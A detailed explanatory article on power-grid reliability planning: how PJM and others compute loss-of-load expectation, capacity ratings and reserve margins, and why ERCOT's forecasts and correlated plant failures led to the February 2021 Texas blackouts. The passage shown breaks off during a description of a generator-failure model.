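PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, had trouble with the second assumption. PJM's *Reliability Calculations and Analysis* (2018) describes a model that built an outage table for every week of the year except the week of the winter peak. For that week, PJM used the recorded outages of the whole fleet, because so many plants had failed together in past winter peak weeks. Rocha Garrido (2024) told PJM's members in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* that PJM replaced this method in 2024 with an hour-by-hour model and kept its target of one day in ten years.

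Models of this kind usually rely on Monte Carlo simulation, which means creating many random versions of a future year and counting how often something happens in them. A typical study works like this:

1. Take the weather of a past year and calculate what the load would be in every hour of the future year under that weather.
2. Raise or lower the load by a random forecast error.
3. For each generating unit, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the unit's forced outage rate, the unit is out. Detailed models also draw how long it stays out.
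4. Go through the 8,760 hours in order. Calculate wind and solar output from the same weather, charge and discharge the batteries, call on customers who accept payment to use less, and import power if neighbours have any to spare. Record each hour in which supply still falls short.
5. Repeat this thousands of times.

The LOLE is the number of simulated days with a shortage divided by the number of simulated years. The LOLH and EUE come from the same runs.

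For each reserve margin they tested, Carden and colleagues combined 40 weather years with seven levels of forecast error and ran each combination with 400 sets of outages, for a total of 112,000 simulated years. If shortage days occurred independently, an LOLE of 0.1 estimated from N simulated years would typically be off by about 1/√(0.1 × N), or 4.5% for 5,000 years and 1% for 112,000. In Stephen and colleagues' slides, a run of about 5,000 samples gave 0.1004 days, give or take 4.3%. Computing power is therefore no longer the main limit on accuracy.

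A shortage of data on extreme weather limits the accuracy of a loss-of-load estimate much more than the number of simulations does. PJM (2025) used 31 years of weather and shifted each year's weather by up to six days in either direction, so that a cold spell that fell on a weekend could also fall on a working day. This made 13 versions of each year and 403 load scenarios in total. To choose how plants perform on a simulated day, PJM groups past days by temperature and humidity and uses plants' records from days in the same group. These records go back only to June 2012. The coldest group has 18 days since 1993 but only seven since 2012, so plants' performance on every extremely cold simulated day comes from the same seven real days. Running the simulation a million times would repeat those seven days more often without adding any information about how plants perform in extreme cold.

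If many plants failed together on one of those seven days, they also fail together in the simulation, a pattern that the outage table loses. In *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, PJM's chief economist, Graf (2025), gives correlated outages across the fleet as a motivation for the approach.

### Uncertain forecasts, storage and imports

Adding uncertainty to the load forecast raises the LOLE even if the forecast is right on average. Suppose the hot-day peak on the six-unit grid is equally likely to be 15% higher or 15% lower than 350 MW. At 402.5 MW, a shortage occurs if two or more units fail, which has a probability of 3.277%. At 297.5 MW, it occurs only if four or more fail, which has a probability of 0.0086%. The average is 1.64%, about seven times the 0.223% for a load known to be 350 MW. The LOLE rises from 0.053 to about 0.19, and six units no longer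 meet the target.

Smaller errors have a smaller effect. On an older version of the test grid, Preston calculated an LOLE of 1.37 days a year assuming no forecast error. Forecast errors with a standard deviation of 5% raised it to 1.91, and a standard deviation of 10% raised it to about 4.0.

The result therefore depends on which errors planners include. Carden and colleagues estimated forecast errors from how past forecasts had turned out, so their errors include mistakes about economic growth. PJM multiplies each day's load by a random factor with a standard deviation of 1.2%, which represents how far its load model misses past daily peaks when given the actual weather. That factor doesn't cover the economy or the number of data centres growing faster than PJM forecasts.

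The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid for much of the central United States, applies a model of recent load to decades of past weather, much as New England's planners do. It uses the latest five years of load and 30 years of weather, according to Kelley's *Load Weather and Renewables in Probabilistic Modeling*.

Planners also have to make assumptions about how operators would use batteries and how much power neighbouring grids would send. A battery that discharges too early in an evening is empty when the worst hour comes. A model will understate the risk if it assumes that operators know the next day perfectly, and overstate it if it assumes that they use batteries poorly. PJM does not model neighbouring grids and instead assumes that imports are worth 1.5% of the peak load, or about 2,500 MW. A review of the model by the consultancy E3, *PJM ELCC / RRS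 Model Evaluation* (2025), suggested that PJM consider valuing imports in finer time detail, using storage more optimally and changing its sampling to capture events that last several days. All three matter most in a long cold spell, when batteries run down and neighbours may need their own power.

### Credit for wind, solar and batteries

A megawatt of solar panels contributes less to preventing shortages than a megawatt of nuclear capacity. Planners measure the difference with the effective load-carrying capability (ELCC). Iowa State University's *Effective load carrying capacity* describes the original sense of the term, which is the extra load a grid can serve after adding a plant while keeping the same LOLE. If a 100 MW wind farm lets the load grow by 15 MW, its ELCC is 15 MW, or 15% of its capacity.

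PJM uses a variant based on unserved energy. It brings the simulated grid to exactly one day in ten years, adds a small amount of one type of resource, and compares the result with adding the same amount of "perfect" capacity that never fails:

rating = reduction in EUE from the resource ÷ reduction in EUE from perfect capacity

The same formula applied to the five-unit grid gives a rating for the sixth unit. Adding the unit reduces the EUE from 102.4 to 8.4 MWh a year, while adding a perfect 100 MW unit would reduce it to 3.5 MWh. The rating is 94.0 ÷ 98.9, or 95%, which is one minus the unit's forced outage rate. The formula gives exactly this result whenever a unit's failures are independent of everything else.

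PJM's ratings for the year from June 2027 look quite different:

| Resource | Rating |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% |
| Customers paid to use less (demand response) | 92% |
| Coal | 83% |
| Gas combined-cycle plant | 74% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 77% |
| Gas turbine without a second fuel | 61% |
| 4-hour storage | 58% |
| Onshore wind | 41% |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 8% |

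Most of the risk in PJM's model is in winter, when the worst hours are often dark, so solar panels add little. Gas turbines are rated at 61% because they perform poorly in the few hours when the model shows shortages. Their rating would be far higher if they failed at random times. Turbines with oil as a second fuel do much better, which suggests that gas supply accounts for much of the gap.

The ratings also depend on one another. The rating for four-hour storage rose from 50% to 58% in a year because PJM changed a rule to make demand response available around the clock. The model now uses demand response in more hours before it uses the batteries, so the batteries have more charge left during shortages.

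### From the expectation to a reserve margin

It's usually easier to keep the fleet of plants fixed and search for the peak load it can serve at an LOLE of 0.1 days a year than to test one fleet after another. Preston's program starts from a range of loads, tries the middle, keeps the half that contains the answer and repeats. On his test grid, it found that a peak load of about 8,199 MW gave an LOLE of 0.1 days a year, while 8,666 MW gave 1 day a year. That 5.7% increase in peak load made shortage days ten times as frequent, and long-range forecasts have often been wrong by more than 5.7%.

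PJM does the same search with its hourly model. For the year from June 2027, the fleet has 198,379 MW of installed capacity, including demand response. PJM converts the peak load it can serve into a margin:

reserve margin = (installed capacity − import allowance) ÷ peak load the fleet can serve − 1

The published margin of 20.0% and the import allowance of 1.5% imply that the fleet could serve a peak of about 163,300 MW without imports. PJM forecast a peak of 164,186 MW, so the required capacity is 1.2 × 164,186, or about 197,000 MW. The fleet exceeds this by 1,356 MW. A peak forecast 0.7% higher would have used up the surplus.

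Because ratings differ so much, PJM also converts the requirement into accredited megawatts, which count each plant at its rating. The fleet's average rating is 77.17%, so a requirement of 1.2 times the expected peak load becomes an accredited requirement of 1.2 × 0.7717 = 0.926, or 92.6% of that peak. Accredited megawatts measure what a little more of each resource would add in the hours when the model shows a shortage, so a requirement below the peak load doesn't mean that PJM is planning for a shortage.

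One can therefore infer little about safety from a reserve margin without knowing what capacity it counts. PJM projects that its required margin will rise to 32.7% by 2035, mainly because new resources will have lower ratings than the plants they replace. The larger margin would meet the same loss-of-load standard of one day in ten years. MISO's target for summer 2026 was 7.9% (MISO, 2026), but MISO counts accredited capacity. Since 2023, it has also calculated the risk separately for each season.

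A better model or new data can change the required reserve margin. The margin rose from 14.7% to 17.8% when PJM introduced its hourly model and new ratings, PJM executive Bresler (2024) told state regulators. In March 2025, PJM put the margin for the year starting in June 2026 at 19.1%. In January 2026, it prepared an update with a new load forecast and another year of weather and outage data, according to Bruno (2026) in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*. ReliabilityFirst's *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) gives the margin for the same year as 18.6%.

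### What the number assumes

An LOLE of 0.1 days a year rests on a long list of assumptions. Studies differ in the details, but most depend on these:

- Units fail independently, or as they did together in a few recent years. The six-unit grid's 0.053 days could be many times too low if a cold day can disable several units at once.
- Plants will be as reliable as in the past. Where a plant is too new to have a record, PJM uses the average of similar plants.
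- The next few years' weather will resemble that of the past 30 or 40.
- The median load forecast is right, apart from the errors that planners have chosen to include.
- New plants will open on time and existing plants will not close early.
- Power can reach wherever customers need it. PJM's model has no transmission limits within its region.
- Neighbouring grids will have power to spare.
- Operators will use batteries and demand response about as well as the model does.

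Studies also differ on when a shortage begins. Some, like the Texas rule, count a shortage before operating reserves run out, and others only afterwards.

Carden and colleagues had worked on adequacy studies across the United States, and in their experience different choices of inputs alone could move the target margin by eight percentage points, or almost 2,900 MW on their 36,000 MW system. Iowa State University warns students that the results aren't accurate in an absolute sense and are better suited to comparing plans. The calculation can show quite convincingly that six units are much safer than five. It is much less reliable as evidence that a particular grid will have 0.1 shortage days a year, which is the figure that the rules in Texas and New York require.

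## What did Texas expect in the winter of 2021, and what happened?

In November 2020, ERCOT expected demand in a normal winter to peak at 57,699 MW. On 15 February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri, demand without outages would have peaked at about 76,800 MW, a third more than expected. Power plants were failing across the state at the same time, and operators cut off power to millions of people in freezing weather. More than 200 people died. Plant failures accounted for most of the shortage, but demand by itself exceeded the worst case in ERCOT's plans.

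### A target margin that bound nobody

In 2021 Texas relied mainly on prices to ensure it had enough power plants, and it adopted its one-day-in-ten-years rule only after the storm. *The Load-Serving Entity Reliability Obligation* (Ming, Olson and colleagues, 2021) describes ERCOT's "energy-only" market, in which companies earn money from the electricity they sell and not from having plants ready. When supply is tight, prices there can rise much higher than in other US markets, and regulators counted on that prospect to persuade investors to build.

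ERCOT's board had a target reserve margin of 13.75%. According to Ming and colleagues, ERCOT's own studies had found that this margin would limit shortages to one event in ten years. The target was therefore based on the familiar one-in-ten standard, in the version that counts separate shortages instead of days. By that count, the February shortage was a single event, although operators shed load on three calendar days.

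No one had to meet the target, and actual margins had fallen short of it for about seven years. If ERCOT's studies were right, Texans should have expected shortages more often than once a decade. The power companies NRG and Exelon paid for the paper, which proposes requiring electricity sellers to secure capacity in advance. Companies that own plants could gain from such a rule, but the comparison with 13.75% uses ERCOT's own figures.

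The 13.75% target was also a poor guide to winter risk. It is a margin over the year's peak load, which in Texas comes in summer. Expected load is much lower in winter, so the same plants appear to provide a much larger margin. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint FERC and NERC inquiry into the blackouts, gives ERCOT's anticipated margin for that winter as 49.8%.

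### The scenarios of November 2020

One or two months before each season, ERCOT published an assessment of whether it would have enough capacity at the peak. For the winter of 2020–21, it counted 82,513 MW of resources. This figure included wind farms at the output ERCOT expected from them at a winter peak, about 7,000 MW, and a small allowance for imports. ERCOT then subtracted load and plant outages under several sets of assumptions. The reserves that remained were:

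| Scenario | Reserves left (MW) |
|---|---|
| Normal load, typical outages | 16,198 |
| Normal load, typical outages, very little wind | 10,919 |
| Extreme load, typical outages | 5,892 |
| Extreme load, extreme outages | 1,352 |
| Extreme load, extreme outages, very little wind | −3,927 |

ERCOT did not publish the last row. FERC and NERC calculated it afterwards from ERCOT's numbers. The fourth row was the worst case in the assessment, with a load of 67,208 MW and 13,953 MW of plants out of service. In that case, reserves would have been below 2,300 MW, the level below which ERCOT thought it might have to declare an energy emergency, but it would not have had to shed load.

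ERCOT attached no probability to these scenarios, though it did give percentiles for their inputs. The extreme load was a 90/10 forecast, and ERCOT called the extreme outages the 95th percentile of what it expected. If one reads both as chances per winter and assumes that load and outages are independent, a winter would exceed both levels about once in 200 years (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). If outages that severe occurred only in winters with extreme load, the figure would be once in 20 years. Cold raises load and also makes plants fail, so the true chance is probably well above 1 in 200, but a reader of the assessment could not tell how far above. An LOLE calculation would at least have required ERCOT to state an assumption about how load and outages are related.

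The extreme forecast, meant to represent one winter in ten, was only 2% above the record of 65,750 MW that ERCOT's load had set less than three years earlier, on 17 January 2018. On the evening of 14 February 2021, before any load shed, ERCOT's load reached 69,871 MW. ERCOT estimates that without the outages, load would have reached 76,819 MW the next day, 14% above the extreme forecast.

Neighbouring operators also underestimated the load, but by less. Load in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), north of ERCOT, would have exceeded the extreme forecast by 5.7%. SPP had produced that forecast by raising its normal forecast by about 5%, so it was hardly a statistical estimate. In the southern part of MISO's territory, the excess was 4.8%.

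### What the forecasters knew in the week before

A seasonal scenario has to cover weather that nobody can yet forecast, but by early February ERCOT could see the cold coming. Its meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January that mid-February could be as cold as the 2011 freeze. On 4 February he told the market that the weekend of the 12th to 14th could be the coldest of the winter.

The load forecasts took longer to adjust. On 8 February, ERCOT forecast a load of 58,728 MW for 8 a.m. on 15 February, about the peak of a normal winter. It later estimated that load at that hour would have been 75,573 MW without load shed. The forecast was 16,845 MW, or 22%, too low, which is more than seven times the usual day-ahead error on a large grid.

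Most of the error came from the temperature forecasts ERCOT fed into its load models. A week ahead, those forecasts were much too warm. A meteorologist can be confident that severe cold is coming without knowing how cold Dallas will be at 8 a.m. on a given day. A single best guess made a week ahead averages over milder possibilities, so it is usually closer to normal than an extreme that later occurs.

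As the weather forecasts improved, so did the load forecasts. FERC and NERC compare ERCOT's forecasts of the highest load on 15 February with the estimated peak:

| Day of forecast | Error | Error in MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | −8.95% | −6,900 |
| 11 February | −4.60% | −3,500 |
| 12 February | −4.12% | −3,200 |
| 13 February | −0.36% | −300 |
| 14 February | −0.05% | −40 |

On 14 February, ERCOT's forecast of the day's peak was almost exact, but its forecast for 8 a.m. was still 3,540 MW too low. The five-day-ahead forecast for the southern part of MISO was 17.9% too low, twice ERCOT's error at the same lead time.

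By 13 February, ERCOT's forecasters knew roughly how much power Texans would want two days later. There was still time to cancel maintenance, and between 8 and 22 February ERCOT cancelled 75 planned outages at 53 generating units. But it was late to buy fuel, because gas traders do most of their next-day business on working days and Monday 15 February was a public holiday. Plants that knew by early Friday 12 February that they would have to run could buy gas for the long weekend more easily than plants that received their orders day by day. ERCOT's forecast that Friday was still about 3,200 MW too low.

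### The night of 15 February

ERCOT has three levels of energy emergency. At the first, it calls on all available generation and imports. At the second, it also cuts off large customers who have agreed to this in return for payment. At the third, it orders load shed.

ERCOT declared the first level at 12:15 a.m. on Monday 15 February and the second soon after 1 a.m. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, an early summary of the joint inquiry, puts the loss of generation at 15,000 MW between 10 p.m. on Sunday and 3 a.m. on Monday, an average of 50 MW every minute. At 1:20 a.m. operators ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shed, enough to make up for about 20 minutes of losses at that average rate.

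The load shedding so far wasn't enough, and the frequency kept falling. Shortly before 2 a.m. it reached 59.302 Hz, compared with the normal 60 Hz. At 59.3 Hz, relays would have started to disconnect customers automatically. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, protective devices could have disconnected power plants from the grid. Operators ordered more load shedding, and the frequency recovered.

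Texas Standard's *Texas power grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds away from collapsing* takes its title from the difference between these two times. The arithmetic is correct, but a blackout would not necessarily have followed at nine minutes, because the automatic load shed had yet to act and plants differ in when they disconnect. Still, if many plants had disconnected at that point, the whole grid could have collapsed, and restarting it could have taken weeks.

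By 4:30 a.m. ERCOT had ordered 10,000 MW of load shed, and by 7 p.m. it had ordered 20,000 MW, the most during the event. From 7 a.m. on Monday to 1 p.m. on Wednesday, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable. Operators shed load for more than 70 hours, compared with 7 hours and 24 minutes in the freeze of February 2011.

SPP shed at most about 2,700 MW and MISO's southern region 700 MW, each for a few hours. Both could draw on the rest of the eastern grid, and on 15 February flows from the east approached 13,000 MW. ERCOT's grid has only a few links to its neighbours, with a total capacity of 1,220 MW. FERC adds that extra imports into Texas would have left less power for SPP and MISO, so stronger links would have both reduced the shortage and spread it.

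### Why the outages did not rotate

Texans expected rotating outages of an hour or so. Many instead lost power for days while others never lost it.

To rotate outages, operators need spare circuits to switch off as they restore others. They exclude circuits that serve critical customers such as hospitals, and they also have to exclude those that automatic relays would cut in an emergency, which in ERCOT cover 25% of peak load. On 15 and 16 February, the load shed varied between 14% and 28% of the peak. At the high end, the circuits already off and those reserved for the relays made up more than half of the load, before counting the critical ones, so few were left to rotate. Operators had to use some of the relay circuits, which weakened the grid's last defence against a collapse.

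ERCOT had cancelled its winter load-shed drills in 2020 because of the pandemic. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers, so some lost power in the load shed just as power plants needed their gas.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, according to FERC and NERC. The UT Austin Energy Institute's *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* reports that 4.5 million homes lost power, which would mean many more people, and puts property damage at more than $195 billion.

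The usual official death toll is 246, the figure in EBSCO's *2021 Texas power crisis*, which lists hypothermia as the main cause. The UT Austin Energy Institute had reported at least 57 deaths in 25 counties, and FERC and NERC reported at least 210. These counts differ mainly because officials kept adding cases as they reviewed deaths over the following months. Some people froze, some died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, and others died of illnesses that the cold made worse. Doctors may record these last deaths as heart or lung disease without mentioning the storm, so the official count is probably too low. It also includes some deaths that the storm would have caused with the power on, though FERC and NERC connect most of the 210 to the outages.

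### Had Texas seen such cold before?

The weather was colder than in 2011, with temperatures across the affected region 22 to 28 degrees Celsius below average, compared with 9 to 20 degrees in the earlier freeze. But FERC and NERC conclude that severe cold and freezing precipitation are "far from unprecedented" in the region. In the winter of 1989, the Houston and Galveston areas had 14 days below freezing within two to three weeks, and lower temperatures than in 2021.

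Past temperatures alone don't show how much power the grid should have been ready to supply, because Texas has grown since 1989. *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?* (Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates how much heating today's population would need if past cold spells returned. It uses temperature records as a stand-in for heating demand, giving more weight to places where more people live. By this measure, December 1989 was worse than February 2021, and cold spells in 1951 and 1983 were nearly as bad. The 1989 storm was more extreme in heating demand per person over both six hours and two days (Texas Climate News, 2022), and the state's population has nearly doubled since then.

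In summarizing their work, Doss-Gollin and Farnham (2021) call cold snaps like this one "fairly common in the state's history". That is a little strong for something that happened four times in about 70 years, or roughly once every 18 years, but it is frequent enough to matter to a planner. If the grid shed load on three days each time, these storms alone would cause about 0.17 shortage days a year (3 ÷ 18), more than the 0.1 that the one-day-in-ten-years standard allows from all causes.

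The weather was rare but on record, and planners could have used that record. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (May 2021) shows one way to do so. Its observed loads begin only in 2004, but it uses temperatures to estimate winter loads back to 1950.

Lee and Dessler (2022), in *The Impact of Neglecting Climate Change and Variability on ERCOT's Forecasts*, write that ERCOT's seasonal assessments relied on only the last two decades of weather. That period includes the freezes of 2011 and 2018 but not those of 1951, 1983 and 1989. With 20 winters of data, a planner can say something useful about the worst winter in ten, but has only one observation of the worst in 20 and none of anything rarer.

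Using more history has a cost. Texas has warmed since the 1950s, so old winters may exaggerate the present risk of cold. Lee and Dessler took a different route, combining an estimate of how weather affects demand with many runs of a climate model, which produce a wider range of possible weather than the recent past happened to contain. Texas State University's *ERCOT Elusive Responses Concerning Optimum Transparency* (2023) sets their results beside ERCOT's:

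| | ERCOT | Lee and Dessler |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely summer peak, 2021 | 77 GW | 77.5 GW |
| Most likely winter peak, 2021 | 57 GW | 60 GW |
| Chance of the extreme summer scenario | 10% | 17% |
| Chance of the extreme winter scenario | 10% | 19% |

ERCOT's most likely peaks and Lee and Dessler's are within about 5% of each other, but their estimates of the extremes differ more. ERCOT treated a peak of about 67 GW as a one-in-ten winter, while Lee and Dessler put its probability at 19%. They published after the storm, when it was easy to see where to look, and their 19% does not apply to the 77 GW of February 2021. But a planner who had believed them would have wanted a plan for much more than 67 GW.

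### Did people use power in an unusual way?

The evidence suggests that load was so high because people heated their homes as usual in very cold weather, not because fear led them to turn up the heating and run every appliance they had.

Sixty per cent of Texan homes and half of commercial buildings rely entirely on electricity for their main heating, according to *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024). In 1997 the share of homes was 41%. Texan buildings also hold heat poorly, so their heating demand is especially sensitive to cold. In cold weather, electricity demand in Texas therefore rises steeply as the temperature falls.

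Each further degree of cold may also add more load than the last. A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, so a house kept at 20 degrees needs 60% more heat at −12 degrees than at freezing. Heat pumps become less efficient in the cold, and many then switch to backup heaters that use two or three times as much electricity for the same heat. A forecaster who fits a straight line to mild winters would underestimate load in a severe one.

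ERCOT's day-ahead forecast is the best evidence that demand responded to temperature much as it had before. Its models were built on past behaviour, and once they had the right temperatures, they put the peak within 0.05% of the later estimate. That agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the "actual" load on 15 February is ERCOT's estimate of what demand would have been if nobody had lost power. Any such estimate relies on past behaviour, so the test partly compares one model with another. The metered load on the evening of 14 February doesn't have this problem, and at 69,871 MW it was already above the extreme scenario before operators had cut anyone off.

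### How much of the shortage came from the load?

A rough calculation separates the error in the load from the error in the outages. It subtracts load and outages from the 82,513 MW of resources in ERCOT's assessment. One column uses ERCOT's extreme outage figure, and the other uses average outages from 15 to 17 February.

| Load | 13,953 MW of outages | 34,000 MW of outages |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter peak (57,699 MW) | 10,900 MW to spare | 9,200 MW short |
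| Extreme scenario (67,208 MW) | 1,400 MW to spare | 18,700 MW short |
| Estimated peak, 15 February (76,819 MW) | 8,300 MW short | 28,300 MW short |

The figures are approximate. Wind is treated differently in the two outage numbers, and the bottom-right figure combines the highest load with an average outage. Operators never shed 28,300 MW, partly because load stayed at its peak for only a few hours and partly because ice on local lines had already cut power to some customers.

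Demand alone would have forced load shedding. If plants had failed no more than in ERCOT's worst scenario, the grid would still have been about 8,300 MW short at the peak, even without holding any reserve. That shortage is serious but well under the 13,988 MW that ERCOT now considers the most it can safely rotate among customers, so most people might have lost power for an hour or two at a time. The plant outages were worse, because with 34,000 MW unavailable, the grid would have run short even at the peak of a normal winter.

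## Why did so many Texas power plants fail at the same time?

So many Texas power plants failed at the same time because the same cold froze their equipment and cut off their gas. ERCOT's worst case for the winter of 2020–21 underestimated load by about 9,600 MW and outages by about 20,000 MW. Outages averaged 34,000 MW over two days in mid-February, which independent breakdowns cannot explain. If 200 equal units each had an independent 5% chance of being out, ten would be out on average, with a standard deviation of about three. Texas was missing roughly 40% of the capacity that ERCOT had counted on, equivalent to 80 of those units, or about 23 standard deviations above the average.

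### How much capacity was out?

ERCOT has published three totals for the capacity lost in the worst hour, at about 8 a.m. on 16 February, all well above 34,000 MW. It first gave 52,277 MW, then lowered the figure to 51,173 MW on 6 April 2021 after plant owners answered its questions, according to T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event*. Three weeks later, an update to ERCOT's *Preliminary Report on Causes of Generator Outages and Derates* (2021) corrected some generators' seasonal capacities and raised the total to 52,037 MW. The three figures differ by only about 2%.

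The larger gap, between 52,000 MW and 34,000 MW, comes from two ways of counting. ERCOT used nameplate capacity, the most a generator can produce. FERC and NERC used the output operators could have expected in that weather. A 100 MW wind farm with an expected output of 20 MW counts as 100 MW in the first total and 20 MW in the second. ERCOT's figure is also for a single hour, while FERC and NERC's is a two-day average. The lower number better measures the power customers were missing.

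ERCOT's breakdown by cause at the worst hour was:

| Cause | MW out | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, such as frozen equipment and iced wind turbines | 27,567 | 53% |
| Outages that began before 8 February | 7,650 | 15% |
| Equipment faults not explicitly blamed on cold | 7,457 | 14% |
| Fuel problems | 6,130 | 12% |
| Loss of a transmission connection | 1,459 | 3% |
| Low grid frequency | 1,262 | 2% |
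| Other or unknown | 512 | 1% |

ERCOT (2021) told Congress that outages in the weather, fuel and frequency categories were all directly linked to the cold. Together they account for 34,959 MW, or 79% of the capacity lost after 8 February. The frequency category is small, but its plants went down because other plants had already failed.

FERC and NERC counted individual failures rather than megawatts, and included the neighbouring areas of SPP and MISO South. They found a total of 4,124 outages, partial losses of output and failures to start at 1,045 generating units. Freezing caused 44% of these failures and fuel problems caused 31%. Another 21% were mechanical or electrical faults, which became more common as temperatures fell. Of the affected units, 58% burned gas, 27% were wind farms and 6% burned coal.

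Fuel accounts for a much larger share in this count than in ERCOT's. One reason is that this count includes SPP, where gas supply was the leading cause of failures. In ERCOT, freezing caused about 48% of failures. Counting failures also gives a small loss of output the same weight as the loss of a whole plant. Freezing was the largest single cause in Texas in both sources.

### Frozen equipment

Many power plants in the southern United States have no building around the boiler and turbine. Some of their most vulnerable parts are sensing lines, thin tubes of standing water that transmit pressure to an instrument. If the water freezes, the instrument sends a false reading, and the control system may shut down an otherwise working plant.

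One Texas coal unit shut down while producing 577 MW because a frozen sensing line gave a false reading of high water in the steam drum. Another frozen line reduced a 932 MW coal unit's output to 360 MW. In MISO, a pump froze because six inches of tubing had no insulation or heating, which first reduced an 899 MW gas unit's output by 238 MW and later shut the unit down.

Ice on wind turbine blades reduced the turbines' output or forced them to stop. Some turbines also shut down automatically below a set temperature. Manufacturers sell a package that lets turbines run in colder weather, but the owners whom FERC and NERC surveyed in ERCOT did not typically buy it. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments and turbine blades from ice could have reduced the capacity with freeze-related outages in ERCOT by 67%.

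In 81% of freeze-related outages, the air was warmer than the minimum temperature the owner said the unit was designed for. About half of the units that froze were never exposed to temperatures below their stated limit. These limits often didn't account for wind, which carries heat away from pipes and boiler walls faster than still air does, or for freezing rain, which can disable equipment that works in dry cold. A planning model that assumed each plant would run down to its stated limit would have missed most of these failures.

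The plants' weak points were known from the 2011 freeze, after which a FERC and NERC report recommended specific protections. These were voluntary, and over 40% of the plant owners and operators questioned in ERCOT and MISO South had not adopted certain recommendations from that report or from NERC's later guideline. In ERCOT, 26 units totaling 3,675 MW had no winter plan. Even among the ERCOT companies that had submitted a declaration of winter preparation, about 82% had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing.

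One objection was cost, and in 2011 owners asked how they would recover the money. A commenter on a proposed NERC standard warned that "it may be another 30 years before a winter event of this magnitude". The next one came in 2021, ten years after the 2011 event. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas later valued the electricity that customers lost in 2021 at $4.3 billion. If such a storm came once a decade, spending up to $430 million a year to prevent the losses would be worthwhile. If it came once every 18 years, roughly the historical frequency of severe cold spells, the limit would be about $240 million a year. Neither figure includes deaths or damage from burst pipes.

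### Gas that did not arrive

Gas wells also produce water, which can freeze and block the flow. In February 2021, some operators shut wells to protect them, and icy roads kept trucks from collecting the water from others. Texas gas production reached its lowest point on 17 February, 70% below its January average.

The gas shortage affected power plants heavily because of how they buy gas. A plant with a firm contract has a right to gas or to space in a pipeline, while a plant with an interruptible contract gets what is left. Only 29% of the gas-fired units that lost output for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both gas and transport, and even those contracts did not guarantee delivery. The cold also increased demand for gas to heat homes. In all, gas supply problems caused 1,121 outages, partial losses of output or failed starts at 357 gas-fired units.

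Gas production also depended on electricity, and the load shedding cut power to some wells and processing plants. The size of this effect determines whether load shedding mainly relieved the shortage or helped to cause it. FERC and NERC attribute 21.5% of the fall in gas production to loss of power in one part of their report and 23.5% in another. Both figures include power cuts caused by ice on local lines, which the inquiry could not separate from load shedding.

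The timing shows that load shedding made the gas shortage somewhat worse but didn't start it. By the end of 14 February, before ERCOT had shed any load, 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel supply problems had already had outages. Loss of power caused 15% of the decline at processing plants on 14 February and 21% on 17 February.

In Texas, some of the power cuts reduced the gas supply to plants that operators still needed, which could lead to more power cuts. Even a modest effect of this kind is hard to fit into the usual loss-of-load calculation, which stops once it records a shortage.

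### What the average outage rate hides

The six-unit grid from the explanation of LOLE shows how a calculation based on average outage rates can miss a shared cause. Each 100 MW unit had a 5% outage rate, and load was 350 MW on ten high-load days and 250 MW on the rest, which gave an LOLE of 0.053 days a year.

Now suppose that one of the ten high-load days is bitterly cold, and that on this day every unit's outage rate is 30%. On the other 364 days it stays at 5%. The average rate over the year is

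(364 × 5% + 1 × 30%) ÷ 365 = 5.07%

A planner who looked only at the yearly record would see almost no difference. Using 5.07% in the original calculation, which assumes independent failures every day, gives an LOLE of about 0.056.

The right calculation treats the cold day separately. The grid falls short at 350 MW if at least three of the six units are out. With a 30% outage rate, the chances are:

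- no units out: 0.7⁶ = 11.8%
- one unit out: 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ = 30.3%
- two units out: 15 × 0.3² × 0.7⁴ = 32.4%
- three or more out: the remaining 25.6%

The other nine high-load days each have a 0.223% chance of a shortage, and each ordinary day a 0.00864% chance, as before. So

LOLE = 9 × 0.00223 + 1 × 0.256 + 355 × 0.0000864 = 0.020 + 0.256 + 0.031 ≈ 0.31 days a year

The risk is nearly six times the original estimate and three times the target. More than 80% of the risk comes from a single day.

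The owners could bring this grid back to the standard either by building more plants or by protecting the existing six from the cold. A seventh unit would not be enough, because the cold day alone would still have a 12.6% chance of a shortage, so the grid would need eight units and a reserve margin of 129%. With the existing six, reducing the cold-day outage rate from 30% to 15% would lower the LOLE to 0.098, just inside the target.

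The effect is even larger on a grid with many small units. Forty-one 10 MW units with a 5% outage rate had an LOLE of about 0.04 days a year. If each unit has a 30% chance of being out on the cold day, the expected outage is about 123 MW, but the grid has only 60 MW to spare. The chance of a shortage that day is 98%, and the LOLE rises to about one day a year. Averaging over many units makes the total outage more predictable, so a shortage is almost certain when the expected outage is about twice the margin.

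The example still assumes that units fail independently once the cold has arrived. That is reasonable for instruments freezing in plants many miles apart, but less reasonable for plants that depend on the same gas pipeline.

### What researchers knew before the storm

Researchers had already measured how generators fail together in bad weather before 2021. Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019) wrote in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* that the usual assumption of independent failures at constant rates had "been shown to be wrong". A working paper with the same results had been available since 2018.

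They used hourly records of 1,845 generators that had served PJM at some point between 1995 and early 2018. After leaving out those with too few failures to give reliable estimates, they had 1,111, with 78% of the total capacity. For each generator they estimated two probabilities: that a working unit will still be working in the next hour, and that a broken one will still be broken. Both depend on the temperature and the grid's load through a logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

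probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βX))

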